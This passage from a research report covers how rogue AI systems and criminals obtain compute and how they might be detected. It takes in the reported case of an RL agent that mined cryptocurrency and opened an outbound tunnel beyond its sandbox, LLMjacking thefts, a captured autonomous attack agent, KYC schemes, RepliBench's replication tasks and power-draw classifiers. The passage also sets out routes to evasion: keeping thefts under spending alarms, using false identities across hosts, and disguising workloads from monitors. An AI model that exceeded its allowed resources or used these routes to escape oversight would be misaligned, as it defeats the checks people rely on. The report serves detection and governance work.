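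The agent had diverted accelerators from training to cryptocurrency mining. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which the team calls the most striking instance. This kind of connection can let an outsider bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. The task prompts did not ask for either action, and the tasks did not require them.

Compute accounting appears to have played no part in the discovery. The team writes that its first signal came from security telemetry, not from training curves, which plot the progress of training. It mentions no billing alarm or unexplained residual. According to the paper, the mining raised costs, but the team gives no amount or duration, so outsiders can't tell how large a loss went unnoticed in the company's usage records. The software that managed the sandboxes could report each one's resource use, but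 the team doesn't describe anyone using those figures to find the mining.

A ledger could easily have missed the agent's extra activity, since the agent was running inside an authorised training job and all its hours may have carried a valid label. Utilisation readings would also have been difficult to interpret, because this kind of training uses accelerators unevenly and extra activity during the gaps need not look strange. Most of the agent's attempts finish quickly, but a few run much longer and leave many accelerators underused in the meantime. The team's software also moves accelerators back and forth between running the agent and updating its weights.

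The firewall could flag the agent's activity because it crossed the network. If the agent had instead used the same accelerators to run a second model on the same servers, it would have produced no mining traffic. The other violations might still have raised an alarm, but the team would have had less reason to suspect it was losing compute.

The agent acted outside its intended sandbox, but the paper does not report that it copied itself to another machine, earned any money or tried to avoid being shut down. Nor does the paper identify who would have received the coins. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, roughly a by-product of learning to use tools freely, but describes no experiment that tests this explanation. It also doesn't mention checking the files the agent was working on for hostile instructions, which could have produced similar behaviour.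 The team doesn't say how many episodes involved mining, so the case doesn't show how often a comparable agent would do this.

### Stolen model calls

Google expects criminals to turn from mining to LLMjacking because they can quickly resell access to models. *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant on 2 November 2026, describes incidents at financial, retail, technology and transport companies on several continents. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some incidents, and reached a total of $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. In 2024, Sysdig had estimated a worst case of $46,000 a day.

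The fastest case involved Jet Night, a service that sold supposedly unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250, and Google believes Jet Night could make a profit only by using stolen keys. Help Net Security reports that one of its suppliers made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. That is about 17 calls a second, $2 a call and $125,000 an hour. The intruders who used METR's stolen key spent about one hundredth as much per hour.

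Cryptojacking consumes resources more gradually than stolen model calls do. To mine faster, a criminal has to start more machines, each of which takes up quota and leaves an entry in the log. Stolen model calls run on machines the provider already operates for all its customers. A thief would need about 3,900 to 6,250 servers with eight accelerators each to run up $125,000 an hour in machine charges, at the rental price of $20–32 an hour given earlier. Few accounts could start that many, but a single key with generous limits can incur the same charges through model calls. A reseller also has many subscribers sending requests at once and a reason to use a key heavily before the victim cancels it.

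The speed of these thefts makes billing data a poor defence. If charges take twelve hours to appear, an eight-hour theft is over before the customer sees any of it. A counter of requests per key could raise an alarm within minutes. *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, from the Polish business site Infor.pl, describes the invoice as a late alarm because the provider treats stolen calls as ordinary use and charges the customer for them. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* relays a similar case from security researchers at Unit 42, in which stolen access also produced nearly $1 million in charges. This may be the same incident, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

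A spike in spending is easier to notice in an account that normally spends little. The Hacker News (2026) reported a Reddit user's claim that a stolen Google Cloud key had generated $82,314 in charges in two days, when the user normally spent $180 a month. Nobody appears to have verified the claim. If it is true, daily spending rose almost seven thousandfold, from about $6 to $41,000, and any sensible alert threshold would have caught it. At a company that spends $1 million a day on models, the same theft would raise spending by about 4%, which a busy week could also do.

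Providers see more than any one customer does, and they have begun to describe how they respond to theft. Google told The Hacker News that it detects and blocks leaked keys when someone tries to use them with its Gemini models. *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company's measures cover both illicit mining and the abuse of AI services through stolen credentials. Google favours targeted intervention over broad disruption of service, which is understandable because suspending an account by mistake may shut down a customer's business. But this probably means that weak evidence of theft leads to a warning or to nothing. Google has published no figures on how many thefts these measures miss or how many innocent customers they affect.

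The published cases mostly involve heavy use. Companies call in Mandiant after they notice something, and a million-dollar charge is hard to overlook. Help Net Security reports that Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. This suggests that victims detect heavy use. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts, which is some direct evidence that victims miss light use. The number of thefts that stay at that level is unknown.

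Google's cases also show intruders disguising their access. One intruder disguised a new account as an internal billing optimisation tool. An auditor who relied on the account's label might have taken it for part of the company's cost controls.

### An agent that looked for more models

The Google cases involve people selling stolen access to other people. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reported on 21 October 2026 that the security company Symantec had discovered an operation in which an AI model was meant to use the stolen compute to carry out further attacks. Over the summer, Symantec had run a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service and recorded what strangers sent to it.

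Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* reports that the operators of an attack tool mistook a decoy for a working model and sent it their agent's complete instructions. These were to look for new targets, steal data and credentials, and install mining software. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The request also described about 74 tools, including some for finding more leaked keys and exposed models. Symantec inferred that the operators wanted the system to sustain itself, with each theft able to support the next.

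TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes an agent that someone built to do what it did, although the headline calls it rogue. "Skynet" was the operators' own name for the autonomous mode. As far as the evidence shows, the agent was following its operators' instructions, which makes this a case of automated crime.

The honeypot captured the instructions without carrying them out, so Symantec could see what the operators intended but not whether a real model would have completed the attacks. Symantec didn't report how many victims the agent had compromised. The honeypot also received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that figure doesn't measure how active this agent was, because most of the requests came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed files.

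Such an agent is harder to notice if it uses a model that the victim hosts on its own server. The provider of a commercial model charges for each token, so stolen use eventually appears on a bill. A self-hosted model has no such charge, and the owner may have only the server's request log and utilisation readings. If the owner has also forgotten to put a password on the server, perhaps nobody checks these records. The mining software in Symantec's case would add little to the accelerator readings, because it mined Monero, a cryptocurrency that people usually mine on ordinary processors, and the script seemed to target servers for security cameras.

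A small theft of compute may be easy to miss because exposed servers receive so many strange requests. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another decoy, which posed as a self-hosted AI server. A public scanning service found it within three hours, and it received more than 113,000 requests over the following month, or about 157 an hour. Of these, 23% aimed to discover or exploit AI systems. By contrast, Zenity Labs, a security research group, found someone directing a coding agent at its decoys with only 18 requests.

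### From criminals to a rogue AI

Methods for detecting cryptojacking would work best against a rogue AI that needs its own machines. A large open-weight model would need a server with accelerators, which would be as suspicious as a miner's machine in an account that normally runs websites. But the AI would not need to contact a mining pool, so the customer would lose the signal that requires no knowledge of the account's past use. The load might also be less regular than a miner's, since inference runs only when there are requests to process. Chip readings can sometimes distinguish mining from other work, but that doesn't help if the victim already runs AI models.

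An agent that calls a hosted model would leave even less evidence, since its requests may look like those of legitimate users, especially if it writes code or searches documents. The main remaining signs are then volume, price and identity, and volume and price are weak signs if the agent uses the model only a little.

Suppose a company spends an average of $10,000 a day on model calls, with random daily variation that has a standard deviation of $1,000. An alarm set at three standard deviations would require an extra $3,000 in a day, far more than an agent stealing $50 of calls a day would add. By the formula used earlier for missing accelerators, it would take (3,000 / 50)² = 3,600 days, or nearly ten years, to detect the theft by averaging daily spending. In the account that usually spends $180 a month, the same $50 would be more than eight times the daily average and would be noticeable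 immediately.

Renting one A100 around the clock costs roughly $50 a day, and one A100 was enough to run the smallest model that copied itself in Palisade Research's experiment. A large operation would need much more. If Redwood Research is right that a catastrophe usually takes a very large number of actions, a rogue AI would eventually have to use more from each account or spread its use over many accounts. Stealing $50 a day from each of a thousand accounts would total $50,000 a day, while each victim might see nothing unusual. The model provider would be in the best position to notice, because it could look for the same source or the same unusual pattern across many customers' keys.

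Whether a rogue AI would keep its use small depends on why it wanted compute. Criminals accept the risk of a spike because they earn money from volume and can replace a key when the victim cancels it. An AI trying to keep a long-term foothold would have more reason to be patient. An agent that takes resources just to finish a task might make no effort to hide, and the ROME agent set off a burst of firewall alerts. The known cases therefore give some reason to expect that monitoring will catch careless systems, but they are weak evidence about whether it will catch careful ones.

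Identity records may still expose an outside thief who uses little compute. A stolen key used from an unfamiliar address can look suspicious on its first request, however little that request costs. An agent already working inside the victim company can avoid this kind of detection by using an employee's account from the company's usual network address.

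## Customer identity records and who rents the machines

If an AI opens its own account with a hosting company and pays its bills, no victim will report strange charges, and the only unusual thing about the account is who holds it. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have long required banks to verify and record a customer's identity before providing a service. Since 2023, researchers and US officials have proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power.

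### What a check on a compute customer involves

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts a list of checks from banking. The checks were designed for companies that train very large models, but a host could apply most of them to any customer.

The host first checks the customer's identity. A company would supply its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and the host would compare these with government registries. An AI is not a legal person, so it would have to borrow somebody's identity, invent one or set up a company. An invented person should fail the registry check. A newly formed company might pass, although a recent incorporation date or a director with no other history would give an investigator a lead. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI that behaves like a computer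 worm and seeks compute to copy itself. They want hosts to verify that every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

The host would also record the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. US rules define them as anyone who exercises substantial control or owns at least 25% of the company. The record would include each owner's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. An AI running a company behind a nominal director would have to name someone who doesn't really control it, and a phone call to that person might expose the arrangement.

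Payment details can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have made hosts record the means and source of payment, along with the internet addresses customers use to manage their accounts. *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the identification rules for banks require neither. These records could show that the same card pays for servers under five names, or that a supposed accountancy firm in Ohio always logs in from another rented server.

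The host also asks what the customer wants the compute for. Egan and Heim concede that hosts can't easily verify the answer, because they promise not to look at customers' code and data, and some sell services that make it technically impossible to look. A host could still compare the stated purpose with the kind of machines the customer ordered, how they are networked and how many hours they run. That comparison might catch someone who claims to be serving a chatbot while training a large model. But an AI running copies of an open-weight model could truthfully describe its work as inference.

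Under the scheme, how thoroughly a customer is checked depends on how much compute they use. Cloud companies bill by the hour, so they can easily convert a customer's chip-hours into a total number of operations. The company would warn the customer at levels such as 50% and 80% of a threshold, and cut off anyone who reached 100% without completing the full check.

The host keeps records of the access it grants or refuses and reports high-risk customers to the government. Most of the suggested warning signs concern foreign states, such as directors with ties to a country of concern, but the list also includes unclear funding, which could fit an AI that had earned its money from scams. Refusals may also be informative. An AI accepted by the twentieth host it tried would leave nineteen refusals on record, but nobody would connect them unless the hosts shared their records.

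### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make these checks compulsory for the largest customers. Their main concern was a gap in export controls, since a Chinese military laboratory that could not legally buy advanced chips could still rent them. They also wanted to give officials early warning of advances in AI. They suggested setting the initial threshold at the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, so that only a handful of developers would have to comply. They left inference compute to later work.

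*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) later proposed a broader plan, in which compute providers would secure AI systems against theft, record how much compute each customer used, verify customers' claims and enforce rules by cutting off access. For example, they could disable an uncontrollable system that behaves like a computer worm. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can probably already use billing information and basic hardware data to estimate how much compute a job used and whether it was training or inference. To establish what data a model was trained on, providers would need access to the customer's files.

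This plan also focuses on very large users and leaves out services that offer ready-made models. An agent that calls a hosted model instead of running its own weights would therefore deal mainly with a company outside the plan. The small server running the agent's own files would be far below any threshold.

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required identity checks on customers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning the rental of basic computing resources on which customers run their own software. The checks had no minimum size, so renting a single server could have triggered them. The rule grew out of Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks.

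However, the rule was aimed at foreign customers. Steptoe explains that a host would have to apply the full check unless it could determine that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. In practice, it would have to examine most of its customers to find out which were foreign. An AI with a convincing American identity could have avoided the full check. Heim and colleagues recommended extending record keeping to domestic customers, but only those using frontier-level compute.

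The proposal also included a duty to report large training runs. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* says that a host would have to file a report if it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could lead to the training of a large model useful for malicious hacking. The duty would not have covered running an existing model.

### The law at the end of 2026

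The 2024 proposal appears never to have become law. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, listed it as not enacted. By then, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which supplied the basis for reporting large training runs. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2025) records the revocation but still lists the 2021 order among the measures against foreign hacking, as does a notice in the Federal Register (2026) from the following March. The 2021 order's instruction to write identity rules for cloud companies therefore seems to remain in force.

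The United States has meanwhile applied export law to cloud customers. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had treated providing cloud computing capacity as outside its export controls since 2009. The bureau narrowed that exemption with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

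Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide a large amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for such companies. If the data centre refuses to share information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) predicts that data centres will need more information about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not entitle them to.

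This should produce better ownership records at large data centres around the world. But the rule is based on where a company has its headquarters, so it would not flag an AI posing as a small firm in Denmark.

Congress has considered broader powers. Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued that the main export control statute does not explicitly address remote access, and the Remote Access Security Act would amend it to do so. The House of Representatives took up the act in January 2026 (Congressional Record). In June, the advocacy group FDD Action still described it as a bill in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If passed, the act would extend export controls to rented chips but would not require every host to identify every customer.

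The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates companies that develop or deploy AI, with extra duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It does not require cloud companies to identify their customers. Egan and Heim reviewed AI policy in the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia in 2023 and described no scheme for identifying compute customers in any of the five.

### RepliBench and the forged identity card

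In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a benchmark that included a test of whether an AI could supply identification if a host asked for it. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining money and compute, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on new machines and keeping it running there. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families. The tests ran in a closed environment and, where possible, used imitations of outside services such as cloud companies and payment processors.

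Two of the task families concern renting under a false identity. In one, the agent must open an Amazon Web Services account and pass simulated email and text-message verification. In the other, it must fool a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system by producing a selfie and a photograph of a fabricated identity card with a matching face.

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* summary reports that the models could navigate cloud providers' websites, start machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency transactions, but failed completely at the know-your-customer (KYC) task. Many tried to draw an identity card from scratch with a basic image-editing library, and the results were much too crude.

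The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. Some failures may reflect unwillingness, because models sometimes refused to continue after noticing they were in a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious.

This result offers limited reassurance about compute rental. The institute included the KYC task mainly because banks and other financial services do these checks, and the simulated cloud sign-up did not require an identity card. If a host requires only an email address, a phone number and a working payment method, an AI's inability to forge an identity card won't stop it from renting machines. That inability would matter more if the AI needed a bank account to pay.

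The finding is also dated, since the models the institute tested are now well over a year old. The institute expected scores on the KYC task to improve substantially because better image generators had come out after it ran the tests. More recent experiments have measured other parts of the process. In 2026, for example, Palisade Research's agents broke into the servers they used, so they never had to open an account or show identification.

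Some newer evidence suggests that automated sign-up works for criminals. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports that Mandiant and Google have seen attackers build automated registration systems to get around spending limits and safety measures on commercial AI platforms. The report does not say how often the registrations succeed or whether any of the platforms asked for identification. Because people built these systems, the systems don't show that a model could register accounts unaided.

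### One server against a training threshold

The schemes for frontier developers set thresholds far above the compute a rogue AI needs. A host would normally calculate a customer's compute by multiplying the hours rented by the chips' theoretical speed. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a server with eight of them could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year.

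*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) suggests screening jobs at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model. The November 2026 export rule uses a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The table converts each threshold into servers with eight H100s.

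| Threshold | Where it comes from | Servers needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute worth about $50 million | Egan and Heim, based on GPT-4 | 180–285 for a year |
| 10²⁶ operations | Executive Order 14110, now revoked | 400 for a year |
| 10²⁴ operations | Seferis and Fist's screening level | 4 for a year |
| 12 million TPP | November 2026 export rule | 95 at the same time |

The first row uses the rental price of $20–32 an hour given earlier. Even at the lowest threshold, one server would have to run for four years before anyone examined the customer. A rogue AI could run dozens of copies of a large model for months without reaching the threshold Egan and Heim proposed.

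Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, which makes the threshold convenient for finding frontier developers. But a rogue AI with one server would fall far below it. Egan and Heim also warned that a threshold low enough to capture every AI model would produce too much information to be useful and heavily burden industry.

A tiered scheme would avoid some of this problem. Egan and Heim suggested combining their proposal with the rules under the 2021 order, so that every customer would go through a light check and only the largest would face a detailed investigation. The light check is the relevant one for rogue AI. The host could verify one identity document and record the payment source and login addresses. Whether this would stop anyone depends on how hard the document is to forge, but the host would at least have the same basic record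 for every customer, whether they rent one server or a thousand.

### Orders split across providers

A customer could also stay below a threshold by dividing a large training run between accounts or providers. This tactic, called compute structuring, resembles one used in banking. When US law required banks to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, customers began spreading the money over several accounts or days, a practice known as structuring.

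Seferis and Fist argue that hosts could probably detect attempts to hide training. A customer might run parts of the training one after another, passing on the partly trained weights, run them side by side on different machines, or disguise training as other work. In their method, each host first sorts its own jobs by total operations, speed and how fast the servers exchange data. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. A job below all three counts as non-training unless the customer has declared that it is training.

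The next step is to add up a customer's training and potential training jobs. Jobs count toward the same total if they ran one after another, or if they ran simultaneously and exchanged a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined jobs run fast enough to train a frontier model within about three or four years, an inspector reviews the customer. Hosts would share their figures with one another or with a central regulator, using code numbers in place of names.

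Seferis and Fist give two main reasons why this should work. Disguising a job can add activity but can't remove the computation that training requires, so the job would still exceed the limits. Machines training one model in parallel also have to keep exchanging updates. Researchers have cut this traffic about 500-fold, but only in small experiments with four sites of eight accelerators each. Seferis and Fist expect that at frontier scale, even a thousandfold reduction would leave a large and regular pattern of traffic.

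*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives a less confident assessment. It also says that a host could watch how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which addresses, but that detection is difficult unless providers share information, and that customers could probably mask the patterns. Seferis and Fist support their method with reasoning about possible evasions and report no trial on real cloud data. The method also requires each host to classify its own jobs, and they acknowledge that the public datasets for this task do not represent frontier training.

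Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would miss parallel jobs that exchange almost no data. They consider this unlikely for frontier training, but the method could also miss separate copies of a finished model. Each copy can answer requests by itself, and copies that coordinate need to send only short text messages.

Suppose a rogue AI rents 100 servers from ten hosts and runs an independent copy on each. Together, the servers could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, 25 times the screening level. Each job reaches only a quarter of that level, runs slowly compared with frontier training and has no fast link to another server. The hosts would therefore correctly classify all 100 jobs as non-training and leave them out of the total.

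To add up the jobs, the hosts would also need to know that the jobs belong to one customer. Seferis and Fist assume that a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme would show this, but an AI with ten false identities would look like ten customers. Comparing payment cards, login addresses and phone numbers across hosts would be more useful for detecting such an AI than comparing workloads.

Competitors may hesitate to exchange such details because of US antitrust law. Egan and Heim note that the authorities have said well-designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

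### What the records are worth after an alert

Identity checks on all customers would be expensive and intrusive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. They expected a compute scheme to cost far less because few customers would reach their threshold, but that argument would not apply to checks on every rented server. The 2024 proposal drew this kind of criticism. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* points out that the proposal's definition of infrastructure included services that direct or speed up web traffic, and that it called for audits and carried criminal penalties. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that the definition lacked "a coherent and rational scope".

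Limiting the duty to hosts that rent out AI accelerators would answer part of this objection. Accelerator rental is a much smaller market, and a customer's name, card and addresses reveal less than the contents of a job would. But many legitimate customers would still have to give the host identity documents, which thieves could steal. The limit would also exempt the small, ordinary servers that agents without weights use.

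A determined customer could go to a host outside the scheme. Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy might move to countries with lighter rules. An AI that needs only one server could rent it from a single careless host anywhere in the world. Resellers create a similar gap because the data centre's operator knows the reseller but may know nothing about the reseller's customers. The 2024 proposal was meant to close this gap by extending the checks to foreign resellers, and the November 2026 export rule does so for customers connected with restricted countries.

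False identities are harder to deal with. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners would help hosts identify who is behind shell companies. The rule took effect in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A willing accomplice or a stolen account would get past an identity check more simply, since the identity on record would be genuine.

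These objections are strongest against the idea that a KYC check could keep a rogue AI from renting a machine, but records can be useful even when the check fails. Heim and colleagues list attribution and forensic work after an incident among the purposes of record keeping, and a file with a false name can still help with both. Suppose a company under attack traces the traffic to a rented server. The host's file might contain an invented name, but also the real sign-up time, the card used to pay and the IP addresses used to manage the account. If the same card had been used to rent eleven other servers, the host could suspend all twelve. Without the file, investigators would have to find the other eleven one by one.

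Hosts already collect much of this information for billing. Seferis and Fist list names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers among the data hosts hold. A legal duty would mainly add verification, a minimum period for keeping the data and a quick way for investigators to request it. Quick access may matter most against an AI that moves between countries within hours, as the agent in Palisade Research's trial did, because a formal request for records from even one foreign host could take far longer.

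## What power draw and chip readings reveal about the kind of work

Hosts can't easily verify what a customer says the compute is for, but electrical readings offer a partial check. An accelerator draws more power for some operations than for others, so changes in its power draw can indicate whether it is training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. In 2026 researchers published four experimental studies of such checks. All four test for secret training by an untrusted operator, so their results do not carry over directly to a rogue AI on an honest owner's machines.

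### Why training, inference and mining look different

Training repeats one short cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the accelerators run a batch of text through the model. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, they calculate how each weight should change. They then exchange their results over the network and update the weights. No accelerator can start the next cycle until all of them have finished, so power draw rises and falls across thousands of accelerators at the same time.

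Measurements of real machines show this pattern. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that a server with eight H100s drew about 82.5% of its rated power for most of a fine-tuning run and fell to about 25% when its chips synchronised. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows regular drops in power across all eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the load on large clusters can fall by 80 to 95% within a fraction of a second, and that this happens every few seconds. The length of the cycle depends on the model and the hardware, and some researchers assume it is about one second.

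The power used for inference depends on when requests arrive. The accelerator first processes the whole prompt at once, which involves heavy arithmetic (prefill). It then generates the answer one token at a time, spending much of that stage waiting for memory (decode). *From Servers to Sites* (2026) puts prefill at 80 to 90% of the chip's rated power and decode at 40 to 60%. A server handles many requests at once, so its power rises and falls with the number in progress. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that inference may involve smaller groups of synchronised servers than training, which makes the swings in a building's total power smaller.

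But the power draw of inference can also be regular. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of individual accelerators ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. In inference runs with a fixed number of requests in progress, many requests finished together and new ones replaced them together, so the power followed a repeating cycle. Cryptocurrency mining usually draws power more steadily than training or inference, because the chip repeats the same arithmetic without waiting for requests or for other chips.

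### Three places to take the readings

An observer can read counters built into the chip, clamp a probe around its power cable, or install a meter for a rack, a row or a whole building.

| Place | Readings per second in the studies | What the readings cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | 1 | Power, temperature, memory use and other activity of one accelerator | Whoever controls the machine's software could falsify them |
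| Probe on the supply cable | 200,000 to 10 million | Current drawn by one accelerator | Someone has to install and guard a probe for each chip |
| Meter at the rack or building | 2 to 20 | Total power of tens to thousands of accelerators | The total doesn't identify the machine |

Data centres already measure power at several levels. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 accelerators. The power supplies in its racks consistently overestimate consumption, so the engineers correct the readings with sensors on the electrical panels that each feed several racks. The main switchboards, further up, are rated at about 3 megawatts. At an average of 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and networking, one switchboard would serve roughly 1,700 accelerators, and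 a single server with eight would account for about half a percent of its load.

### Readings from a single accelerator

Chip counters are the easiest option because NVIDIA's chips already produce them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. The counters covered power, temperature, processor and memory activity, memory in use, clock speeds and data transfers. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including 36 of cryptocurrency mining.

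Rahman and Tajdari divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power and how regularly power rose and fell. They used a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, to classify each window as training or not training. It was 98.2% accurate. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows without training, which would produce many false alarms across a large fleet.

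This result depends on the changes over time. In a separate test, Rahman and Tajdari compared the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in training with the ratio in 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100. About 35% of these fell within the range typical of training, so a classifier that used this ratio alone would often mistake other work for training.

A probe on the supply cable measures only current but can take readings much faster. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the supply cable of one H200 and took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a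 brief dip in current when the chip updated the weights, probably because memory speed limits that step. Accuracy was still about 95% at 1/256 of the original sampling rate, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contained only prefill, whereas a real server also spends much of its time on decode. A later experiment suggests that such gaps in training data can matter. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt two of their classifiers from the published recordings and applied them to new recordings from an H200. The version trained to resist disguises labelled all of the ordinary prefill as training, while the version without that training mislabelled only 2.4%. The rebuilt classifiers were less accurate than the originals even on the original data, so this is not an entirely fair test of the originals.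 Classifiers that use chip counters seem to transfer better between machines. When Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on eight of nine GPU models and tested it on the remaining one, it was more than 99% accurate whichever model they left out.

Both teams also tested deliberately disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. To estimate its performance on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family out of the classifier's training data and tested it on that family. The average detection rate was 92.2%. For two families designed with full knowledge of the previous classifier, the rates were 87% and 43%, the lowest of any family. Disguised training spread over several accelerators was much easier to detect, with rates of 99.6% or higher.

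Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises. When they left a disguise out of the classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on it, the classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and 48 to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in current raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69% in the examples they measured.

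Chip counters are reliable evidence only if nobody can falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can, which is reasonable for a customer who controls only the programs running on a rented machine, but not for an operator who controls all the software, unless the hardware protects the readings. An outside auditor's own probe avoids this problem because software on the machine can change the work but can't falsify the probe's measurements. Even a smart plug at the wall can add information. Rahman and Tajdari compared one with the counters during 49 runs on a desktop computer. Some of the disguised runs made the computer's main processor work hard, which raised the power at the plug but did not appear in the GPU's counters.

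### How to follow a wandering line

A meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than thousands of probes, but it measures only the combined power of all the machines. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to find the training cycle in that total. Any fluctuating signal can be treated as a sum of regular waves of different frequencies, and a spectrum shows how strong each wave is. A training run that repeats once a second produces a narrow peak, called a spectral line, at one cycle per second. Inference usually spreads its fluctuations over many frequencies and produces no such line.

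The line's frequency varies, though. If a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested, every other chip in the run has to wait, and the cycle might slow from once a second to 0.9 times a second for several minutes. The peak would then spread across nearby frequencies, and a detector that looks for it at a fixed frequency might miss it.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed the Viterbi algorithm, which other researchers have used to track changing frequencies in sonar and gravitational-wave data. They cut five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, they measured the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. They divided each strength by the median for that frame and took the logarithm. We can call the result the frequency's brightness in that frame.

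The results form a grid with 36 columns for time and 23 rows for frequency. A training run should appear as a bright trail across the grid, moving up or down as the cycle speeds up or slows down. The algorithm finds the path with the highest score, where

*V* = (total brightness along the path − number of rows moved up or down) / 36

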